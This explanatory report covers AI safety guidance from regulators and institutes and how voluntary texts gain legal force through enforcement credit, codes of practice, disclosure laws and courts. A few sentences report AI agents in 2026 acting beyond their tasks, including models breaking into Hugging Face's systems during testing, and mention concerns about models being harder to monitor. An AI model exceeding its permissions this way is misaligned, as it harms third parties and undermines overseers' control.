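# Regulators' guidance on AI safety: writing it, using it, and deciding whether it should bind

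## What regulators' guidance on AI safety is and who issues it

Regulators' guidance on AI safety consists of documents in which public authorities describe how to build, test, release and monitor artificial intelligence (AI) systems without causing serious harm. Its readers range from the few companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to ordinary businesses that put a chatbot on their website. In these documents, the authority either recommends a way to act safely or explains how to comply with an existing law. The guidance itself creates no legal duty, but a company that ignores it may well break the law it explains.

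This report uses the word "regulators" somewhat loosely. A regulator is a public body with legal power over companies, but several influential issuers of guidance have no such power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart are technical institutes, government bodies that test AI and publish practices but cannot compel anyone to adopt them.

### Guidance and its neighbours

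Four other instruments are easy to confuse with guidance. One is a binding rule, a requirement in a law or regulation that an authority can enforce with a penalty. For example, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, prohibits nine practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

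A code of practice is a detailed set of measures, often written jointly by officials and industry, that a company may sign or follow to show that it complies with a law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code) includes measures on how a company organises itself internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment in the code that requires a developer to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

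Technical standards come from standards bodies, whose members agree on a specification that laws and guidance can refer to. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should run a management system for AI, and auditors certify companies against it. A report from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists areas in urgent need of standards, starting with terminology and including testing methods, security and training data.

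A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without any law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) described it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) was accurate but incomplete. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

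A document's title is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, is guidance by the definitions above despite its name, because companies follow it voluntarily and following it is not a formal route to compliance with an AI statute. It is more useful to ask who wrote a document and what an authority can do to a company that departs from it.

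### Three kinds of guidance

Some guidance explains existing law. New Zealand has no AI-specific legislation, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI security and cyber washing for New Zealand businesses*, so a regulator there has to work from older statutes. On 18 November 2026 the country's Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, published guidance on how the Fair Trading Act 1986 and the Commerce Act 1986 apply when a business uses AI. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) quotes the deputy chair, Anne Callinan: "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility." On that view, a shop is as responsible for a chatbot that misstates a customer's rights as for a shop assistant who does. The Commission also recommends practical steps, such as having boards monitor where the business uses AI and how it influences decisions.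 The duties under these Acts concern misled consumers and distorted markets, a wider and milder sense of "safety" than the one frontier developers focus on.

The institutes specialise in guidance on technical good practice, which describes methods that seem to work, whether or not any law requires them. In early 2025 AISI published principles for evaluating the safeguards that developers put on frontier models against misuse. The American institute, a centre within NIST, has produced more guidance of this kind. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for testing language models and AI agents (systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions). Another NIST draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on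 New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST has also announced a third draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI's help than without it.

All three are drafts, and NIST calls the practices in the benchmark document preliminary. Technical guidance on AI is typically tentative because the science of measurement it describes is young. A company that treats it as settled engineering gives it more weight than the agencies that issue it do.

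A statute can also order an authority to write guidance. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to produce guidelines on applying the law and names subjects that they must cover, including the prohibited practices, the transparency duties and the definition of an AI system. The European Commission has published guidelines on the prohibitions, with legal explanations and practical examples, and on the definition, which help a company work out whether the Act covers its product. Their content is much like that of New Zealand's explanations of law, but the European Commission was required to cover these topics. The New Zealand Parliament's *Fair Trading Act 1986* (1986) gives the Commerce Commission a general function of disseminating information, and the Commission decided for itself to publish a document on AI.

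### A change of vocabulary in the United States

American documents from late 2026 need some translation. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Under the order SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, reported Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The order itself leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

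"Superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, but in a federal document it now covers an ordinary chatbot. Usage is also uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

The NIST centre has changed its name twice, along with the vocabulary. It was the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People searching for its work need to try all three names.

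### Why the issuer's powers matter

A company reading a regulator's guidance should ask what the regulator can do next. The Commerce Commission's *Transparency statement* lists powers to investigate, to prosecute criminal offences and to take civil action, and the Commission uses them. The day after it issued its AI guidance, according to its *News and updates*, it announced charges against Air New Zealand under the Fair Trading Act, alleging that the airline had misled passengers about compensation for disrupted flights. The case does not involve AI, but the Act is one of the two statutes that the AI guidance explains. A business can reasonably read the guidance as a preview of the arguments the Commission would make against it.

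CAISSI is part of NIST, whose *Artificial intelligence* page describes a "nonregulatory" mission. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit covers guidelines, voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its documents are more relevant to engineers than to lawyers, because following them does not show that a developer obeys any law, and departing from them for a good technical reason does not break one.

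A company may also be franker about a failed safety test with an institute than with the body that could fine it. That frankness has limits, since CAISI coordinates with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. European readers of CAISI's advice may want to bear in mind that its remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

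The European Commission writes guidance on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also enforces those rules, through its AI Office. For the practices the Act prohibits, the Commission writes the guidelines, but national authorities do most of the enforcing. A company that relies on those guidelines assumes that its national authority will read the law as the Commission does. That is probably right, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

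### The main issuers

The EU and US entries in this table are current as of late 2026. The other six give the edition in use in January 2026, so anyone relying on one should check with the issuer whether it has been replaced.

| Jurisdiction | Main issuer | Document | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, including its AI Office | Guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system (2025); GPAI Code (2025) | Guidelines not binding, but the AI Act behind them is; signing the Code is voluntary |
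| US | CAISSI at NIST, with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA | Key practices for incidents in training and evaluation (October 2026) | Voluntary |
| UK | AISI; Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) | Voluntary |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry; Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.1 (March 2025) | Voluntary; the AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties |
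| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Guidelines to the AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Guidelines not binding; the Act has bound companies since 22 January 2026 |
| Singapore | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) | Voluntary |
| Australia | National AI Centre | Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025) | Voluntary |
| China | National cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Not binding; separate binding rules cover generative AI services |

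None of these documents binds a company by itself, but the laws behind them differ. The EU and South Korea each back their guidance with a general AI statute that carries penalties, and China regulates particular kinds of AI service. The United States has no comparable federal statute behind CAISI's practices, though state laws such as California's SB 53 impose some duties.

### From 2023 to late 2026

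The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The document accompanied the safety policies that officials had asked leading developers to publish, and offered a "potential menu" of nine processes for a very small number of companies. Six of them match promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023, such as model evaluations, security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Officials suggested two of the others, on monitoring misuse and auditing training data.

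The remaining process, responsible capability scaling, connects the others. A developer assesses a model's risks before building it and again before releasing it. The developer specifies in advance the levels of risk at which it will act, in terms testable enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached them. It commits to particular protections for each level and prepares to pause development or release if they are not in place. The officials wrote that the science of evaluation was too young to yield tests that would reliably catch every risk, so developers should also consider expert forecasts and odd results from exploratory work. They also disclaimed any legal force, writing that the text was not "government policy that must be enacted" and that some of its measures might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

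The EU and the US then took different approaches. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Its rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), so European guidance on frontier models has been backed by enforcement since then.

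President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) three days after the UK document appeared. The new US AI Safety Institute then drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST 800-1, and the SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 members, submitted comments in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). President Trump discarded the Biden policies on returning to office in January 2025, and that July his AI Action Plan called for removing "onerous" regulations, according to the White House's June *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration still prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a position the vice president restated in September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The institute nonetheless survived under new names and kept publishing guidance, which a government that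 dislikes regulation can easily keep because it is voluntary.

That work became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents in a number of incidents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and that went beyond the limits of their tasks. None of the nine headings in the UK's 2023 list covers an AI system that oversteps in this way while its developer is training or testing it, so companies had little official advice to turn to. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models. European officials had legal powers.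 Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups pressed EU leaders to back full enforcement of the EU AI Act.

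## How non-binding guidance gains legal effect

Nobody can fine a developer for ignoring the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. But one of the developer's AI agents might break into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's models did at the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Prosecutors, EU officials, California's attorney general and the other company's lawyers may then want to know what a careful developer would have done, and the October document is an obvious place to look. These people can give guidance legal effect by treating it as a ground for leniency, a recognised way of complying with a statute, a promise the company has to keep, or evidence in court.

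### Credit in enforcement

Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so prosecutors could charge many more companies than they do. To choose among them, they consult the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's internal rulebook. It lists as one factor the quality of the company's compliance programme, meaning the policies, training, controls and internal investigations meant to keep staff within the law. Under the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors assess the programme both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges. A company can therefore still benefit from repairing a bad programme after the offence.

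On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors how to apply this factor to companies that develop, deploy or use AI. His nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations and prescribes no particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. The department said it does not aim to be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It wrote the memo with its Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

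*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the memo's principles. Under these principles, using AI does not change the elements of any offence. Unexpected behaviour by a system does not make anyone a criminal, and delegating a task to a system does not protect anyone from prosecution. Prosecutors look for responsible people who took part with the state of mind the offence requires, which may be knowledge or, for some offences, wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding a fact that one suspects).

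Under most statutes, finding a company's AI controls deficient does not establish guilt, because it does not show that anyone intended a crime. The memo notes a few exceptions, including the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial institutions to run an anti-money-laundering programme. Under that Act, a bad programme can itself be the offence. Prosecutors may give credit to a programme that failed to stop misconduct if it directed attention and resources to the serious risks. A company that detects a problem early enough to fix and report it has strong evidence that its programme was working.

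Two parts of the memo are directly relevant to engineering. Under the first, on delegation, prosecutors are to examine what the company permitted an AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks of the work. Setting technical permissions and instructing the system to "follow the law" will not be enough to show that the controls were effective.

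The other concerns records. Robinson gives the example of an agent that reprices a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. If federal investigators later examine the deal, they will want a reliable account of what people told the agent, what warnings they received and what the agent did. One of the memo's sample questions is whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers. The memo also singles out zero data retention, in which the company running the model does not store prompts and outputs. Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company using the agent kept other evidence. Many companies choose zero retention to protect personal data, and it is unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted its logs to comply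 with a privacy law.

Robinson reports that the memo also describes September's voluntary White House accord as informative. Within ten weeks, the promises companies made in the accord had become something a prosecutor might consult when judging a company's controls, quite possibly those of a company that never signed.

At best, the credit allows a company to avoid prosecution altogether. Under the Criminal Division's policy, prosecutors decline to charge a company that voluntarily disclosed the misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right in good time, unless the offence has aggravating features. The division does not do this often; the department reported five such decisions in 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in March 2026 the department replaced its separate policies with a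 single one, which covers all corporate crime except antitrust and has tiers of outcome.

When prosecutors do charge a company and it is convicted, an effective compliance programme can reduce its fine under the federal Sentencing Guidelines. Judges must consult these guidelines but need not follow them, so they are themselves an example of influential non-binding text. A convicted company starts with a culpability score of 5, and the judge multiplies a base fine by between 1 and 2. An effective programme takes off 3 points, and at a score of 2 the multiplier falls to between 0.4 and 0.8, which cuts the fine by 60%. However, only 11 of the 4,946 companies and other organisations sentenced over thirty years received this reduction, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (US Sentencing Commission, 2022). This is probably partly because organisations with good programmes are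 seldom sentenced. The credit that matters comes earlier, from prosecutors, and is much harder to measure.

A company that ignores the memo faces no penalty unless something goes wrong. It then has a weaker case for leniency and may lack the records it needs to defend itself. Its liability can be civil as well as criminal, since a footnote in the memo reminds prosecutors of the civil False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the government.

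A company that follows the memo has no guarantee either. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced the guidance, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said it was meant to provide "predictability", but the task force may revise it as the technology changes. Blanche has also described the department's enforcement policies as internal guidance for prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Deputy Attorney General's Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025). A company that gets less credit from a prosecutor than it expected cannot challenge that in court.

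### A recognised way to comply

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is much closer to law, because the AI Act specifies the legal effect of following a code. The Act requires "providers", the companies that develop a model and put it on the market, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros).

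Those duties are mandatory but vague. A provider that must "assess and mitigate" a risk will want to know how many tests to run, and the Code supplies that kind of detail. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a provider may rely on the Code to show compliance until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

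The Commission therefore mainly checks whether a signatory does what the Code describes, while a company that doesn't sign has to build its own case for compliance from the beginning. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision removed any duty under the Act. Signing may also help a company that faces a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the company's commitments under a code when setting the amount.

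For its first year the Code had no enforcer behind it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to use a set of powers that 高 (2026) lists by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*:

- Article 91: demand documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92: evaluate a model, and obtain access to it for that purpose.
- Article 93: require a provider to take corrective measures.
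- Article 101: impose fines.

According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and include evaluating a model before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The 3% rate is less than half the 7% maximum for practices the Act prohibits. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information, without first showing that anything is wrong with its model.

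The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the contents in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A separate, larger batch of questions concerned copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a second request, and a company that does not answer that one risks a fine.

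In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler considers the letters' heading, "Simple request for information", misleading. Mätzler founded a firm that represents model providers before EU authorities, and so sees the process first-hand but also has a service to sell. On Mätzler's reading, the AI Office expected each provider to have drafted its documentation, appointed its representative, and either signed the Code or matched it by "complying with its three chapters another way". This slightly overstates the legal requirement, because a provider that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act and not the Code's chapters. In practice Mätzler is probably right, because officials who have one detailed description of good compliance will measure every provider against it.

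The Commission then increased its pressure on AI companies. Asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Uuk summarises them, covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

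These steps are all questions. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk also describes, urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, removals from the market and fines follow, which suggests that the Commission had not yet used these measures. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU has limited means of checking. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A provider that signs the Code and then quietly neglects part of it is breaking its word and may be breaking the law, but the EU still has to detect the breach. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models, and these may prove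 more useful than its own inspections.

American states do the same thing on a smaller scale. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review. To qualify, the company must otherwise substantially comply with NIST's voluntary risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

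### A duty to publish promises and keep them

In the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), California's legislature made each large developer write its own document as the test of compliance, rather than adopting an official one. The act gives the state power to enforce what the developer writes.

The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to a list of subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the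 security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, by one of several listed means, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Official guidance enters the law through the first item on that list, which requires the developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer need not adopt any of them. It could presumably satisfy this requirement by stating that it finds NIST's drafts unconvincing and explaining what it does instead. But the statute also obliges the developer to comply with its own framework, so if the framework commits it to particular NIST practices, those practices bind it for as long as the commitment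 stands. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Only the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on how serious it is. Violations include failing to publish the framework, failing to follow it and failing to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. A large developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. It is negligible for the biggest developers, and the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt them more.

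SB 53 contains another, less noticed mechanism that turns guidance into law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will comply by meeting the federal standard. After that, any failure to meet the standard violates California law, even if the federal agency called its document voluntary.

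A weakness of this approach is that companies have a reason to make vague promises if they can be penalised for breaking precise ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the level of detail in these frameworks as one of the main choices California still faces in carrying out the law. The report still defends the general design, because legislators who act early risk locking in bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Disclosure gives them evidence about the risks and which protections work, so that later rules can be better. This argument depends on government being able to check what companies disclose, so the report recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation.

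Ziosi names New York and Illinois as states with frameworks inspired by SB 53. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers on similar terms. It is stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and setting penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that sells in every state will most likely write one framework to satisfy all of them, so the strictest law on each point tends to set the practice everywhere.

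### What courts do with guidance

In the United States, an agency that wants to issue a rule with the force of law normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules, which give the agency's view of what existing law means, and policy statements, which explain how the agency intends to use its discretion. An agency can issue either one quickly, but neither binds the public.

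In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change an interpretive rule without asking for public comment, just as it may issue one, because such rules lack "the force and effect of law". The Department of Labor had advised in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were generally not entitled to overtime pay, then reversed its position in 2010 without asking for comments. The lenders' trade association sued and lost. But the Court's reasoning also protects companies, because an agency that skipped the comment procedure cannot later treat its document as binding. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside an entire guidance document on monitoring air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency was applying it as if it were a rule.

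Blanche's memo on AI is a policy statement in this sense, which helps explain its repeated disclaimers. A more immediate reason for them was a February 2025 memo in which the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, told the whole department that guidance violates the law if it skips rulemaking yet claims to directly affect private parties' rights and obligations. Bondi's memo, the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), was the latest development in a long argument about how far the government's lawyers may rely on other agencies' guidance.

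In 2018, under the first Trump administration, the Department of Justice barred its civil lawyers from using lawsuits to convert guidance into binding rules (*Associate Attorney General Brand Announces End To Use of Civil Enforcement Authority*). The department then added the policy to the Justice Manual. It could still use a company's familiarity with a guidance document to help prove that the company knew what the law required, according to Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Revisits the Brand Memorandum*. Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the restrictions in 2021, and a later attorney general, Pam Bondi, withdrew Garland's policy. The department revised its policy again in 2026, and Vela thinks the revision may give healthcare companies a stronger basis for contesting cases that rest on Medicare guidance (*DOJ Policy Creates New Defense For Physicians, Health Cos*).

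The dispute between the two sides is narrower than the reversals suggest. According to PubKGroup, Garland accepted that a breach of guidance can never by itself be the basis of an enforcement action. The two sides disagree about how much guidance may help to prove a breach of binding law. The courts have moved against the agencies on this question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view may still persuade them. According to the National Law Review, that decision had already put the department's reliance on guidance in doubt before Bondi acted.

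NIST's practices on AI do not interpret any statute, so a judge has no reason to treat them as authority on the law. But a judge may well treat them as good evidence about engineering.

European courts give official recommendations somewhat more weight. The leading case is *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), which the Court of Justice decided in 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi had worked in Belgium and sought compensation there for a hand disorder. The Belgian authorities refused because the condition was not on the national list of occupational diseases, although the Commission had issued recommendations in the 1960s that encouraged countries to compensate workers more widely. The Court held that a recommendation creates no rights that a person can enforce in a national court, but that national judges must take recommendations into consideration, particularly when these help to interpret a national law that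 implements them or when they supplement binding EU rules. A judge can still decide against a recommendation after considering it.

It is uncertain how far this duty extends to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, because guidelines are not formally recommendations. In *Expedia* (C-226/11, 2012), a competition case, the Court held that national authorities may take a Commission notice into account but need not. By contrast, the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005) that an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct limits its discretion, and cannot depart from them without good reason if that would mean treating companies unequally or defeating their legitimate expectations. A model provider that follows the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models therefore has a fairly good argument if the AI Office later takes a different view. A company that relies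 on the guidelines on prohibited practices has a weaker argument, because it will usually be dealing with a national authority.

Lawyers can also use guidance in court when no regulator is involved. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, and in the US and Britain the central question is usually whether the company took reasonable care. Statutes rarely answer that question for a new technology, so lawyers present evidence of what careful people in the field do. Practices published by a government agency are convenient evidence of this.

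A statute can specify the legal effect of guidance, as Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 does for the Highway Code, much of which is advice. A driver who disregards that advice is not liable for that reason alone, but either side in a lawsuit may rely on the failure to help establish or disprove liability. American courts have generally reached a similar result for safety codes and industry standards without a statute. A jury may hear that the defendant departed from the standard, and why.

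Compliance is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm they would otherwise have avoided. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI developer that follows every draft from NIST faces the same risk if a cheap and better safeguard was available, as will often be the case in a fast-moving field. Legislatures can offer more certainty. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

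### Why companies obey guidance that does not bind them

Companies often don't feel free to depart from guidance when they have a better idea, although the doctrine suggests they should. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, investigated why in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). The study began as work for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Parrillo interviewed 135 people, including agency officials, industry lawyers and executives, and members of campaigning organisations, in fields such as medicines, banking, aviation and environmental protection.

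Critics of guidance had long suspected officials of using it to impose rules by the back door. Parrillo found that companies do often face strong pressure to comply, but traced most of it to the way the underlying laws and organisations work rather than to bad faith. Four sources of pressure recurred in the interviews:

- **Prior approval.** A company that needs a permit or a licence before it can sell anything will do what the agency suggests, because an argument costs months even if the company wins it.
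- **A continuing relationship.** A bank or a drug company deals with the same officials on many matters, and does not want to spend its goodwill on one of them.
- **The company's own staff.** Compliance officers often favour following guidance, partly from professional conviction and partly because their standing inside the company depends on it.
- **Fear of enforcement.** When an investigation is likely or the penalties are ruinous, few companies want to be the test case that establishes whether the guidance was right.

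Parrillo also examined why officials rarely grant exceptions, even though they usually promise in their guidance to consider other approaches. Considering an alternative takes staff time. An exception for one company also brings complaints from competitors that have already paid to comply, and requests from others that want the same treatment. Officials who refuse exceptions may simply be trying to be fair and consistent.

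The study's interviewees were not a random sample, so it cannot show how common each pressure is, and it predates any regulation of frontier AI. Still, the four pressures make it possible to guess where AI guidance will have force. The most powerful one is missing in the United States, where a developer needs no federal approval to release a model. CAISI has relationships with developers through its voluntary agreements, but it cannot impose penalties. In the EU, the fear of enforcement is now real, and developers' relationships with the regulator matter too. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received the August request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company could reasonably conclude that cooperating informally spares it formal requests.

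### Judging how binding a "voluntary" document is

The table sets the routes side by side.

| Route | What the company does | What the authority does | If the company ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement credit (US Justice Department memo) | Runs a compliance programme that covers its AI and keeps records | Weighs the programme when deciding on charges and settlements | Nothing at first; a weaker case for leniency if a crime occurs |
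| Recognised way to comply (GPAI Code) | Signs, or shows compliance by other means | Asks for information, evaluates models, orders measures, imposes fines | It must prove that its own methods are adequate; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if it breaches the Act |
| Disclosure duty (SB 53) | Publishes a framework, describes its use of standards, keeps to what it published | The state attorney general sues | No penalty for rejecting a standard openly; up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework |
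| Interpretation by courts (*Perez*, *Grimaldi*) | Follows the official reading of a law or argues for another | US judges may find the reading persuasive; EU judges must consider formal recommendations | It risks losing if the court agrees with the authority |
| Negligence | Follows recognised practices or records why it did not | A court treats the practices as evidence of reasonable care | The claimant has an easier case, though not an automatic win |

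One can decide which row a document belongs in by imagining that the company departs from it, something then goes wrong, and the company has to explain itself. This is more reliable than going by the word "voluntary" on the cover, which gives little indication. The following questions show how hard the explanation will be.

1. Does a statute or regulation attach a consequence to following the document?
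2. Must a company that takes another path prove that its path is good enough?
3. Has the company signed the document, or told the public that it follows it?
4. Can the body that wrote the document, or one that has announced it will consult it, penalise the company?
5. Does the company need that body's approval or goodwill for anything else?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the document carries nearly as much weight as law. The third question depends on the company's own conduct, and is the one executives are most likely to overlook when they approve a press release. The last comes from Parrillo's study and is not a question of legal doctrine, but it may matter a good deal in an industry with few companies and few officials.

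For a company that has signed the GPAI Code, the answer to each of the first four questions is yes. Refusing to sign changes only the third answer. For Blanche's memo, only the fourth answer is yes, and the memo matters mostly to companies that already have some reason to worry about prosecutors. The answers for the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA vary by developer. A large developer that has never mentioned the practices can depart from them freely, and at worst should expect to be questioned about it in a negligence trial. If a competitor has promised in its California framework to follow them, the same departure could cost it up to $1 million.

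## How companies, universities and government produce guidance together

Guidance with this much influence needs well-informed writers, but none of the groups involved knows enough to write it well alone.

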